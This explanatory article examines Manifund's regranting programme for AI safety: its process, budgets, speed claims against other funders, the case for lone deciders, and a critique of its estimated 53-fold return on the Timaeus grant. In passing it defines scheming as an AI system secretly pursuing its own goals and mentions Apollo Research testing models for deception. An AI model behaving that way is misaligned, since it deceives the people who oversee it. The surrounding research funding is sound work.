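# Manifund's Case for Fast, Small AI Safety Grants

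## What is a Manifund regrant, and how long does it take?

Manifund is a US charity whose website lets donors fund charitable projects, chiefly in AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the prediction-market site Manifold Markets, started it in 2023, and it now has the equivalent of about two full-time staff. Since May 2023 it has offered regranting, which divides a donor's money among several people, called regrantors, who each give away their budget at their own discretion. Regrantors usually keep a full-time job in the field. The regrantors Manifund announced for 2025 included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the independent researcher Richard Ngo.

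Manifund names three earlier programmes that inspired its regranting. The FTX Future Fund gave budgets to individual regrantors. It depended on the FTX cryptocurrency exchange and ended when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises giving for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, lets about 40 people approve "Speculation Grants" from their own budgets, outside its large rounds. Fast Grants, a 2020 programme for Covid-19 research, aimed to answer scientists within 48 hours. Chen knew the Future Fund as a recipient, because an offer from one of its regrantors started Manifold Markets' first investment round. The FTX collapse also slowed other funders in the same circles, and Manifund gave those delays as one reason for starting its programme.

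### From proposal to payment

A regrant often begins when a regrantor hears of a project through work or friends and offers money before anyone has applied. People looking for funds can also post a proposal on Manifund's site, where regrantors and the public can back it, much as on Kickstarter. This open call drew 150 proposals in 2023, but Manifund noticed that regrantors generally preferred to fund projects they had started themselves.

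After deciding on a grant, the regrantor writes an explanation, which Manifund publishes with both parties' names, the project description and the amount. Manifund advises anyone whose project needs confidentiality to apply elsewhere.

Manifund's staff then check that the grant is, as Manifund put it at the launch, "legitimate, legal, and aligned with our mission". Registered charities and individuals are eligible, and companies may be after further investigation. Political campaigns are ineligible, and lobbying generally is too. Manifund can veto a grant for any reason but expects to defer often to the regrantor. So the regrantor alone judges whether the research is promising, whether the applicant can do it and whether the price is fair.

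Manifund scrutinizes projects more closely when the regrantor has a stake in them. In one version of its rules, regrantors may fund their own projects subject to that scrutiny. In a stricter version, they may do so only "in certain circumstances" and generally may not pay their own salaries.

The last step is paperwork, and many recipients use Manifund because it handles this for them. An independent researcher or a three-person group that isn't a legal entity usually cannot take money from a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that many wealthy donors give through. As their fiscal sponsor, Manifund receives the donation as a registered charity, gets the grant agreement signed, and sends them the money by bank transfer. It asks large donors to add 5% towards its running costs.

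### Who holds the budgets

In 2023 an anonymous donor chose five prominent regrantors, with up to about $400,000 each, and Manifund chose a second group with about $50,000 each. Many in the second group had little or no record of making grants. Manifund called this approach "hits-based delegating". It expected some of these regrantors to do nothing, and some did. Two of the small budgets went to Chen and to Rachel Weinberg, Manifund's engineer, whom Chen had just married. A commenter on the launch post objected that this looked like favouritism. Chen replied that they both needed to make grants to build a good site for other regrantors.

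By 2025, Manifund had written criteria for choosing regrantors. It looked for people with good taste in projects, which it compared to an early start-up investor's skill, and at least five hours a month to talk to applicants and write up grants. It also wanted regrantors in places and subfields that other funders covered thinly, and it mostly passed over professional grantmakers, who could already direct money in other ways. For 2026, Manifund shortened the list to "taste, dealflow, and hustle", where dealflow means a steady supply of promising projects. It also became more open to professional grantmakers and proposed inviting staff from large funders, who sometimes come across projects too small or too odd for their employers.

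Manifund advises regrantors that good regrants are often "local, small & fast". Local means that the regrantor knows the project through their own network and that larger funders probably don't know about it. Small refers to the recipient, because an organisation that has already raised $1 million or more should be able to get big funders' attention without help. Fast means covering urgent needs, such as computing time or travel, and Manifund leaves an organisation's yearly budget to larger, slower funders. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a 2025 review for Manifund, Jesse Richardson reached much the same conclusions from past grants and considered large sums to well-funded organisations a poor fit. Regrantors are free to ignore this advice.

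### How much money is involved

The programme is small. The anonymous donor put up $1.5 million in 2023, and Manifund paid for the second group of regrantors mostly out of a grant from SFF. By the end of the year, 16 regrantors had about $1.8 million between them. Manifund wanted to grow quickly and applied unsuccessfully for $5 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder. Its *OpenPhil Grant Application* (2023) reported a waiting list of qualified regrantors for whom it had no money.

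Manifund first announced its 2025 programme with ten regrantors, each with at least $100,000 to give, and $2.25 million raised. Thirteen regrantors eventually took part. According to Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, they made 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026, spending $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. The dashboard lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors over the programme's whole life, totalling $5.1 million. About $3.1 million of that was granted outside the 2025 cycle, mostly in 2023 and 2024.

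*Regranting in 2026*, Manifund's next appeal, set a minimum of $2 million, enough for 10 to 15 regrantors with $100,000 each. The target was $5 million, which might fund 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 more with $50,000 each. Manifund has not announced a result. It has also begun recruiting people who will supply at least $50,000 of their own money and use Manifund for the logistics.

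Much larger sums pass through the website without going through a regrantor. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds what, puts total donations on the platform at about $5.9 million in 2025 and $7.05 million in the first ten months of 2026. These totals include gifts from the public and from other funders who use Manifund to make payments. One of these funders, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), made $2.77 million of grants through its Manifund account in those ten months, more than the regrantors spent in the whole 2025 cycle.

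### What "under a week" measures

Manifund's main claim about speed, from its 2025 announcement, is that it can go from "grant recommended" to "money in grantee's bank account" in less than a week when the need is urgent. That time is counted from the regrantor's decision, so it excludes the weeks an applicant spends looking for a regrantor, answering questions and waiting for a write-up. The claim also covers only urgent grants, and the average time might be different.

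At the 2023 launch, Manifund gave an estimate that covered more of the process. It expected most regrants to begin with a conversation between the regrantor and the recipient and to take less than two weeks from there. The estimate still excludes the time it takes to get that conversation.

Manifund has published no figures for the time from application to decision, though it said in its review of 2023 that its grantees "get their money faster" than those of some other funders. The dashboard lists the month of each grant but not the date of the application. The closest figure is a target of deciding in about a week, set by the Falcon Fund, a $500,000 call for proposals that the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch has led on Manifund since April 2026.

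In individual cases, the early stages can be very short. In 2023, the regrantor Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 for computing costs to projects under the researcher Ethan Perez, who had contacted him a couple of days before. A year later, in *5 homegrown EA projects seeking small donors*, Austin Chen appealed for money for a survey of AI safety research and added that Nanda had paid the minimum of $8,000 while Chen was writing.

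Other applicants had to wait for a regrantor to decide, however quickly Manifund could then send the money. In the programme's first week, regrantors committed about $70,000 to six grants, less than Chen had hoped. Manifund's *What we're funding (week 1)* guesses that regrantors were busy, that write-ups took a while, and that regrantors were playing "funder chicken", each holding back to see whether another would pay. The five regrantors with large budgets were slower still. Much of their pool was unspent until the last weeks of 2023, when several of them recommended grants at once and promised more than was left. Manifund had to turn down two recommendations that it would normally have approved.

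### How long other funders take

Other funders publish times too, but they start and stop the clock at different points.

| Funder | Time | Clock starts | Clock stops | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrants | Under 1 week | Regrantor's recommendation | Money in the bank | Best case, "when needed" |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | 5 days | Application | Decision | Average, November 2026 |
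| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | 12 days | Application | Decision | Average, November 2026 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 6–8 weeks | Application | Response | Stated time, November 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving, open calls | Up to 3 months | Application | Decision | Stated limit, November 2026 |
| SFF main round | 161 days | Deadline, 22 April 2026 | Recommendations, 30 September 2026 | Actual dates |

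Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, finds most of its grants through its own research, but it also runs open calls, including one for training programmes and other work that brings people into the field. Decisions in that call take at most three months, and small requests can go faster. When Matt Putz, then at Open Philanthropy, pointed out in 2024 that it made most such decisions in "3 months or less", Chen admitted reading this as "about 3 months", because funders so often take all the time they allow themselves. Applicants for more than $500,000 were told to expect three months or longer.

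The main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is slow by design. Several evaluators, called Recommenders, assess the same pool of applications and advise the donors. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes twelve Recommenders, divided among three tracks with different priorities. There were twelve again in 2026, and every application with guaranteed eligibility went through all three tracks. SFF's chief executive acknowledged in September that the process had delayed grant decisions, but SFF had planned for a wait of about five months and had told applicants in advance to expect an answer in September. SFF also took about five months to award Manifund $90,000 in 2024. Chen thought that year was unusually slow and put the normal wait at two to three months.

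For years, people seeking a small grant in this field usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Its managers each scored a proposal, and the fund paid for those whose average score reached a set level. In a comment on Manifund's launch post, someone who had worked with the fund described this system and agreed that it was "overkill for many small grants". Chen thought that averaging made sense above some threshold, perhaps $100,000, but preferred to move faster below about $20,000. The LTFF closed to new applications in August 2026 after making only 20 grants in 2025. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, takes applications at any time and lists a response time of six to eight weeks, though in November its form carried a notice that answers were taking longer than usual.

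Besides regranting, Manifund recommends two other funders for their speed, BlueDot's Rapid Grants and AISTOF. BlueDot Impact is a training organisation that began making grants on a large scale in 2026. Its Rapid Grants go up to $20,000, and the form takes about 15 minutes. By 1 November it had made 1,181 of them, averaging about $3,000 each. BlueDot reports an average of five days from application to decision, which it achieves without giving outside experts their own budgets, as regranting does. Manifund publishes no such average.

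AISTOF is more like Manifund. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps with money from several donors. It has about one full-time employee and has made more than 150 grants. It has no application form and doesn't publish decision times. Manifund suggests that people who want AISTOF funding post a proposal on Manifund and hope Zhang sees it.

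## Why might one person deciding quickly do better than a committee?

Manifund usually defends quick decisions and individual discretion together, but BlueDot's five-day average shows that a funder can be fast without regrantors. A panel can answer within days, while a single regrantor can leave a proposal unanswered for months. Some of Manifund's arguments support speed regardless of who decides, and others support letting one well-placed person decide, however long that takes.

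### An earlier start

Chen argues that a project that learns a month sooner that it will be funded can often start hiring and working a month sooner. That month may be worth more than usual in AI safety, because some research will only help if it is ready before AI becomes much more powerful. Manifund (2026) tried to show how much more by citing AI 2040, a scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project. As Manifund reads it, the leading AI company will be three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research and development. Manifund infers that "helping an AI safety project start 3 months earlier is really valuable".

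The conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from the three-month lead. That lead is the time the company could spend on safety, at the critical point, before a rival caught up. A safety project that starts three months sooner in 2026 gains three months of ordinary work, several years before that point. The two are comparable only if the project's results still matter at the critical point and nobody else would have produced them in the meantime. The scenario is also an unreliable source for the number. The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* "a recommendation, not a prediction". *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the group also thinks slowing down for a few months would not give safety teams enough time.

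A simpler calculation gives the argument some support. According to the scenario, superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, would have arrived in 2030 without government action. The start of that year was about 42 months away when the scenario was published. If a project's value is proportional to the time it has before then, a three-month delay would reduce that value by about 7%, and a five-month wait, like the one for SFF's main round, would reduce it by about 12%. If only a year remained, a three-month delay would reduce it by 25%.

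A slow decision can lose a grantee to another job. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022) describes a regrantor who came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student, and offered to pay for Leach to work full-time on biosecurity. Leach also had a pending offer from a law firm. The Future Fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and Leach chose biosecurity.

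Funders who favour speed often point to Fast Grants, the Covid-19 programme that helped inspire Manifund. It received 4,000 serious applications within a week and made more than 260 grants in 2020, according to RealKM's *COVID-19 pandemic demonstrates both strength and weakness of science funding models* (2021). The organisers later surveyed recipients, and Tyler Cowen, the economist who directed the programme, reported some of the results in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), on the blog Marginal Revolution. Of those who answered, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", and 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without it.

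Those percentages come from grant recipients telling their funder how valuable its grants had been. The survey left out rejected applicants, so it can't show how many of them found money elsewhere and did the work anyway. Fast Grants also had an easier job than Manifund. Only principal investigators already working on Covid-19 could apply, and a large share of the grants went to top-twenty institutions, which had presumably checked the scientists' ability when hiring them. A Manifund regrantor may back someone with no employer and no track record.

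Fast Grants used 20 outside reviewers rather than lone deciders, according to *Early stage funding markets for science* (Asparouhova, 2023). The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants*, a plan for a second round, combined a review team of the same size with a promise to answer within 48 hours. Two US National Science Foundation programmes skip outside peer review and usually deliver money in less than a month, while typical federal science grants spend nine to twelve months in review, according to *How the NSF Moved Faster Than the NIH*, from the think tank IFP. A funder can therefore save time either by dropping the panel or by making it work faster.

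### Projects that a committee would average away

Manifund argues that regrantors make more speculative grants because they decide alone and are accountable for the result. Averaging reviewers' scores works against unusual projects. If three reviewers score one proposal 9, 3 and 3 out of 10 and another 6, 6 and 6, the averages are 5 and 6. A fund that requires an average of 6 will choose the second proposal, even though one reviewer rated the first much higher. In hits-based giving, where a few large successes have to make up for many failures, the divisive proposal might be the better bet.

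Asparouhova, who interviewed science funders and their grantees in 2022, found several programmes that look for a "champion" instead of a consensus. Impetus Grants, which funds ageing research, tends to pay for a project if at least one reviewer strongly supports it. The blogger Scott Alexander's ACX Grants backed a biochemist who wanted to automate tests of cell culture media, the mixtures in which cells grow. Several of the biologists Alexander consulted doubted that anyone else would use the results but badly wanted them themselves.

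But both programmes still asked several people. Their experience is a reason to stop averaging scores, which a fund can do without handing the decision to one person. It could show each proposal to three reviewers and fund it if any one of them insists. This would take longer than asking one person but might catch an obvious mistake. A champion can also be wrong, and if any of ten people can approve a project alone, one person overrating it is enough to get it funded. Asparouhova points out that champions stake their reputations and lose influence after several bad bets, but by then the money has been spent.

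The Future Fund's assessment of its own regranting gives some idea of how much difference it makes to let individuals decide. The fund gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Its staff screened recommendations for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours, and otherwise mostly deferred to the regrantors. By mid-June 2022, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Beckstead and colleagues estimated that about 80% of this, by value, went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring to anyone.

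The 80% figure is a share of the money, so it is weak evidence of how much lone judgement mattered for grants of the size Manifund usually makes. Eleven large grants accounted for $23 million, while the 110 grants under $50,000 came to about $2 million. The staff could have disliked every one of those small grants and still arrived at 80%.

The Future Fund could have run a better test. It also gave more than 50 people a short form for recommending grants but no budget of their own, and it assigned people to the two schemes partly at random. Comparing the two groups' grants would have shown what discretion adds to local knowledge. Beckstead and colleagues did not report this comparison in June. They planned a fuller review after October, but the team resigned in November when FTX collapsed.

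### People whom large funders never meet

The Future Fund started regranting because "large funders aren't always aware of the best opportunities". Manifund gives the same reason, adding that any grantmaker's knowledge is limited by their network, region and expertise. A regrantor who hears about a promising person can also approach them first and offer funding, as happened with Leach. Manifund contrasts this with Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF, which it describes as relying on applications. That description is unfair to Open Philanthropy, which finds most of its grants itself.

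The evidence here is better than for most of Manifund's arguments. Beckstead and colleagues thought most of the regrants were opportunities the Future Fund wouldn't otherwise have known about, and that they were about as good as its other grants. The fund's open call did worse at finding new people. It drew over 1,700 applications and funded 69, but most of the interesting ones came from people already working in the fund's areas or in effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding in this field. The call was open for only three weeks, which may have been too short for outsiders with full-time jobs. Beckstead and colleagues were also judging their own programme within months of its launch, before the projects had results. And a project unknown to the Future Fund might still have been funded by someone else.

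Regrantors help less if they all know the same people. Manifund's staff admitted in 2023 that their first group of regrantors was heavily concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area. That July, Chen asked another funder, Lightspeed Grants, for money to give budgets to 5 to 20 "offbeat individuals", some of whom might have no connection to effective altruism. Recruiting from other countries may not be enough, since one of the first regrantors, who lived in Latin America, said that living there had basically no effect on which projects they chose.

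Large funders also pass over some projects they do know about. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* describes looking for grants that were too small or too politically awkward for others. In those cases the regrantor's advantage is freedom to act, and knowing more people adds little.

### The first $100,000 and the last

Some donors ask why they should give to part-time grantmakers when full-time ones exist. Manifund replies that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". Someone with $100,000 can fund the best few projects they know, while a professional with many millions has already funded the obvious choices and is picking among weaker ones. So even a worse judge of projects might do more good with the next $100,000.

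This argument works only if the professional is running out of good projects. A fund that turns away strong applicants for lack of money could still do a lot with another $100,000. Manifund expects Anthropic and OpenAI staff to donate more money than good projects can use, which would strengthen its argument. The argument was weaker in 2023, when the FTX collapse had left the field short of money.

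The newcomer's favourites must also be projects that the professional would have missed or refused. Otherwise, the newcomer only frees up the professional's money for the same weak grants at the end of the professional's list.

Manifund offers no figures for this claim, and it acknowledged in its 2025 announcement that grantmaking may improve with practice, so experienced grantmakers may achieve more with the same budget. The Future Fund's view that regrants were about as good as its other grants compares averages, whereas Manifund's claim is about the next dollar. Sempere (2023), in *Quick thoughts on Manifund's application to Open Philanthropy*, considered Manifund's value "still to be determined" and suggested comparing its 2023 grants with those of the larger funders.

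### Adding regrantors instead of staff

A foundation that wants to give away more money has to hire, train and manage people it can trust. Manifund thinks it is easier to give a talented person a budget and increase it if the grants are good. The Future Fund recruited quickly, going from 20 regrantors in late February 2022 to more than 100 in early April. But by mid-June, more than half of its regrantors had made no grants, and the programme had spent less than a third of the $100 million or more that the fund had set aside.

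Regranting saved the Future Fund's staff time. Beckstead and colleagues reported that they spent less than half as much time per dollar on regrants as on the open call, even though the average regrant, at about $185,000, was half the size of the average open-call grant. Their figure excludes the regrantors' own hours, which the fund paid for. Manifund's first regrantors were volunteers. If all 13 regrantors in the 2025 cycle had worked the five hours a month that Manifund looks for, they would have spent about 975 hours on 146 grants, or under seven hours per grant. That is not much time per grant, but it comes from people who could otherwise be doing AI safety work. Sempere considered Chen's engineering time a major drawback of Manifund for the same reason.

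Manifund also has to know which regrantors are good before it can increase their budgets. In 2026 it was still working out which of its 2023 grants had succeeded, so for the first few years it has to judge regrantors by their reputation and by how promising their grants look. It hasn't yet shown that it can grow, either. It had 16 regrantors at the end of 2023 and 13 in the 2025 cycle. Its waiting list in 2023 suggests that it was short of donors, and easier recruitment doesn't fix that.

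### Who pays first

Manifund says that "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for someone else to go first, is common across charitable funding. It held up Manifund's own regrantors in their first week. A regrantor who pays at once ends the wait, and the published explanation of the grant gives other funders a reason to look at the project. Manifund believes that public comments from two regrantors helped Timaeus, a research group it funded early, raise more from SFF.

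Some evidence from outside charity suggests that early money attracts more. Asparouhova cites the economist Sabrina Howell, who found that an early-stage research grant from the US Department of Energy roughly doubled a company's chances of raising venture capital. Howell thought this was because companies used the money to develop their technology. If so, a public endorsement with little money behind it might achieve less.

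A first grant can also discourage other funders, because the project then needs their money less. Dividing a budget among many regrantors may even make the waiting worse, since each has more people to wait for. A commenter on Manifund's 2026 post recalled reading that SFF's evaluators were less willing to fund a project if they expected Coefficient Giving would.

The same commenter suggested that large funders should pay early ones back. If a small fund gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gave it $500,000, then $50,000 of the later grant would go to the small fund. Small funders would then have a reason to seek out projects they expect larger funders to like, which they currently have a reason to avoid. SFF's Speculation Grants already work similarly. Ordinary regranting gives more people the money to fund a project first, but they still keep more of their budget if someone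 else funds it first.

### When speed beats accuracy

Suppose a quick decider picks a good project with probability *p*, a committee does so with probability *q*, and waiting for the committee loses a share *d* of the project's value. If a success is worth 1, the quick grant is worth *p* on average and the committee's grant is worth *q*(1 − *d*). The quick decider does better on average when *p* > *q*(1 − *d*).

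Let the committee be the better judge, with *q* = 0.25 against *p* = 0.20.

| Case | Quick decider | Committee | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay destroys 25% of the value | 0.20 | 0.1875 | Quick decider |
| Delay destroys 10% of the value | 0.20 | 0.225 | Committee |
| Delay destroys 25%, and some grants do harm | 0.17 | 0.1775 | Committee |

One person deciding quickly and a committee do equally well when the committee's delay destroys 20% of the value. If value is proportional to the time available, as in the calculation for 2030, a three-month wait destroys at least that much only when 15 months or less remain. For a five-month wait, the threshold is 25 months.

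The last row assumes that a harmful grant does as much damage as a success does good, and that 3% of quick grants are harmful against 1% of the committee's. Subtracting 0.03 from the quick decider's result in the first row and 0.01 from the committee's puts the committee ahead. The quick decider led by only 0.0125, so the committee comes out ahead if its checks prevent harm in more than 1.25% of grants.

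Checking also costs money, and that cost takes up a larger share of a small grant. If reviewers spend $1,000 worth of time on a grant, that is 10% of a $10,000 grant but only 0.5% of a $200,000 one. The real share is higher, because reviewers also read the applications they reject. If each application cost $1,000 to review and one in ten were funded, reviewing would cost as much as the $10,000 grant itself. Review costs may be one reason why Longview, a philanthropic advisory organisation, rarely considers grants below $200,000, as Manifund reports.

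In 2023, Chen similarly suggested deciding quickly on grants below about $20,000 and using several scorers for those above perhaps $100,000. Chen favored speed for small grants because teamwork requires coordination. Chen put a question mark after both figures and gave no rule for grants in between.

Most of Manifund's regrants are probably small enough that Chen preferred a quick decision, since the 146 grants of the 2025 cycle averaged about $14,000. Some are far larger, such as the $200,000 for Ethan Perez's projects in 2023. Grant size isn't always enough to decide how quickly to act, though. Leach's $175,000 grant was well above the level at which Chen would want several opinions, but a slow answer might have lost Leach to the law firm.

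## What have Manifund's grants achieved?

By July 2026, Manifund's 331 regrants, totaling $5.1 million, had gone to 201 projects. Manifund's public records show who received the money, but it is much harder to find out what they did with it. Manifund has publicly followed up on only a few projects, and its claim that regranting has already paid for itself rests on one of them, the research group Timaeus.

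### Many small grants and a few large ones

The median grant in the 2025 cycle was about $6,500, less than half the average of $14,000. Three-quarters of the grants were for about $10,000 or less, but most of the money went to larger ones.

| Size of grant, 2025 cycle | Grants | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $10,000 or less | 110 | $537,000 | 27% |
| Between $10,000 and $50,000 | 26 | $601,000 | 30% |
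| $50,000 or more | 10 | $845,000 | 43% |

The small grants are varied. Ryan Kidd, who made more of them than any other regrantor, gave $502 to help a researcher travel from China to a conference and $7,000 to a musical about AI safety. A few had nothing to do with AI, such as Chen's $5,000 grant to a project on organ donation eligibility.

Six of the ten largest grants, worth a total of $550,000, went to three organisations already well known in the field. Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors, including smaller grants. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, received $135,000 from four regrantors. Forethought and Lightcone together received a quarter of the cycle's money.

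Manifund's usual advice is to leave established organisations to larger funders. Manifund (2025) applied this even to MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, preferring grants to its trainees over a grant to MATS itself. Lightcone is also established, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $410,000 for it in the second half of 2023 alone. But two of the regrantors who backed Lightcone wrote that it had trouble getting money from the usual funders. If they were right, Manifund's reason for leaving it to those funders doesn't apply. A third, Marius Hobbhahn, gave it $25,000, though he acknowledged that the money had been meant for individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals.

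Forethought is a harder case, because larger funders could have read its research for themselves. Still, one regrantor, Neel Nanda, asked it to apply and gave it $200,000. Another, Ethan Perez, had some private evidence of its value, because its work had given Perez and several collaborators new research topics. A third, Alexandra Bates, thought it seemed "at least somewhat funding constrained".

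The other four large grants are closer to what Manifund recommends. Two went to Lyptus Research, an early-stage group in Sydney, which got $150,000 from Joel Becker and nothing from anyone else on the site. Gavin Leech gave $85,000 towards a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI. Nanda gave $60,000 for a blogging fellowship, believing that existing funders had missed it.

### How Timaeus got started

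In 2023, Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues proposed six months of work on developmental interpretability, an approach to explaining neural networks by studying how their internal structure forms during training. They wanted to know whether this structure appears in sudden jumps, or phase transitions. They wrote in their Manifund proposal that they had secured no other funding but had applied to SFF and Lightspeed Grants.

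That August, four regrantors gave the project $143,200. The main one was Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland at MATS. Richardson points out that a donor who might know of Hubinger's expertise still couldn't know what he knew about Hoogland.

The team launched as Timaeus in October. SFF and Lightspeed then awarded it a combined $455,400. By early 2025, it had grown from four people to eight and had about $2.5 million for the year (Timaeus, 2025). Much of this came from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Good Ventures, lists the grants of $1,557,000 in *Timaeus* (2025).

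In June 2026, Timaeus merged into a new nonprofit, Resolution, along with researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Resolution works on mathematical and experimental methods that could give people good reason to be confident that a superintelligent AI will be safe before they train it. A month later, Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

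Timaeus also produced research, and by 2024 it had found phase transitions in small models, according to its *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. Larger models developed in stages but without the same sharp jumps. Richardson thought these results successfully answered the original question, while admitting to only a shallow understanding of the field. Adam Gleave, who supported a second Timaeus project in 2024, was impressed by the team but more doubtful about the theory, because similar mathematical approaches had explained less than people hoped.

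Hoogland says the regrant let the team "start months earlier than we otherwise would have". This is believable, since the SFF and Lightspeed money arrived later that autumn. Hoogland's statement also suggests that Timaeus would have existed without Manifund. The team had applied to both funders before the regrantors acted, and Richardson thought it would probably have received that money anyway. The regrant may also have helped Timaeus raise money later. Hoogland is "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support played a significant role in that fundraising, but can't know how SFF would have decided without it.

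### Manifund's 53-fold return

Manifund has tried to put a number on this success by treating Timaeus as a start-up and its donors as investors. It estimated that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, then gave Timaeus a more cautious 20% of the credit for the $160 million grant. The calculation has three steps:

- 20% of $160 million is $32 million.
- Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, and $32 million is about 53 times as much.
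- The regrantors' $143,000, multiplied by 53, is worth about $7.6 million.

Manifund compares this with the $5.2 million budget of its whole regranting programme to date and concludes that the first Timaeus grant would more than pay back that amount, even if every other regrant had achieved nothing.

The result depends heavily on the guess that Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit. The programme breaks even at about 14%. Four of the seven founders Resolution lists came from Timaeus, so 20% isn't excessive. But Resolution's research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, and Manifund acknowledged that Irving might deserve a lot of the credit.

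The $160 million isn't all guaranteed, either. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. If only the base grant is counted, the regrantors' stake falls to about $5.2 million, which just covers the programme's cost.

Manifund also left out dilution, which reduces the fraction of a start-up that earlier investors own when it sells new shares. Manifund assumed that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of itself each year, but it didn't reduce the 2023 investors' stake to account for the later sales. If Timaeus had sold 20% in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the regrantors would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of their original stake.

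| Version of the calculation | Value of the 2023 regrant |
|---|---|
| Manifund's own | $7.6 million |
| Only the $108 million base grant | $5.2 million |
| Three later rounds, each selling 20% | $3.9 million |
| Both changes | $2.6 million |

With dilution at that rate, Timaeus would need about 27% of the credit for the full grant before the programme broke even.

Even the lowest figure in the table is 18 times what the regrantors paid, but all of these figures measure money raised, not good done. Resolution will spend its $160 million on salaries and computing, and the grant reflects what one funder hopes that spending will achieve. Resolution describes its research as a set of bets, "all of which could fail". If they all do, the regrant will have helped to create a large expense without the results the funder hoped for.

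The calculation also doesn't measure the value of funding a project first. Manifund treated all donations in 2023 as a single funding round, so a dollar from SFF later that year earned the same 53-fold return as a dollar from Hubinger in August. By this method, the $455,400 from SFF and Lightspeed would now be worth about $24 million. SFF's share came from a round with six evaluators, the kind of slow process that Manifund says regranting improves on.

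A fairer test of speed would credit the regrantors only with the time they saved. Suppose they brought Timaeus forward by three months and changed nothing else. In August 2023, 77 months remained before 2030. If a project's value is again proportional to the time left, three months were worth about 4% of the total, or about $1.2 million if the total is Manifund's $32 million. That would still be an excellent return on $143,000, but it would cover only about a quarter of the programme's cost.

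Resolution's funding also complicates the contrast between quick regrantors and slow institutions, because Coefficient Giving confirmed the $160 million six weeks after the first conversation.

### First money and extra money

Manifund lists several other successes in its appeal for 2026. They are more convincing where Manifund was the first funder, since a project that already had large backers would probably have gone ahead without Manifund's money.

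The grant to Rob Long is a good example of a small sum changing what someone did. Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, wanted a desk and access to AI models but was unsure whether to ask for them. In October 2023, Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of research, time that Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". The grant can't explain everything Eleos did, but no other funder seems to have been about to pay for those five weeks.

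Chen gave Neuronpedia its first funding, $2,500, in July 2023. The project began as a game about interpreting neural networks and later became a set of free research tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Several larger funders have since supported it.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, was running on $35,000 a year when Becker and Hubinger gave it about $38,000 in 2023 and 2024. This was its first outside funding, and it let the founder, Jordan Schneider, cut back on paid consulting. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff. Its readership roughly doubled to 51,000 between the first regrant and Richardson's review in 2025. ChinaTalk also covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media noticed it. Becker thought other philanthropists had avoided ChinaTalk because they lacked expertise on China and feared the politics.

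The first grants to Timaeus, Long, Neuronpedia and ChinaTalk add up to about $191,000, less than 4% of what regrantors have given away. Becker made two of them, but Becker's account of how they came about only partly supports Manifund's argument about personal networks. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker recalls expecting a large professional network to be the main advantage. Of Becker's eight grants, only Long's came from private knowledge, and only one other from asking contacts for recommendations. Becker was nonetheless the first donor to nearly all eight projects, and most later raised significant money elsewhere.

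Apollo Research got more money from regrantors than any of these, but needed it less. Three regrantors gave it $335,000 between August and December 2023. Apollo had launched that May with eight people, and Manifund acknowledges that it already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. It has since grown to about 40 people and tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Manifund puts the return on this regrant at about tenfold, based on its estimate that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026. That calculation has the same weaknesses as the one for Timaeus, and there is less reason to think the regrant changed when Apollo started.

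Joseph Bloom had been working independently for six months when Chen and Marcus Abramovitch gave $25,000 to fund six more. During this time, Bloom released SAE Lens, a software library now widely used to study what happens inside language models, and later joined the AI Security Institute. Lightspeed also awarded Bloom $52,000 in the second half of 2023, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Without the regrant, Bloom might have had a gap in funding but probably wouldn't have had to give up the work.

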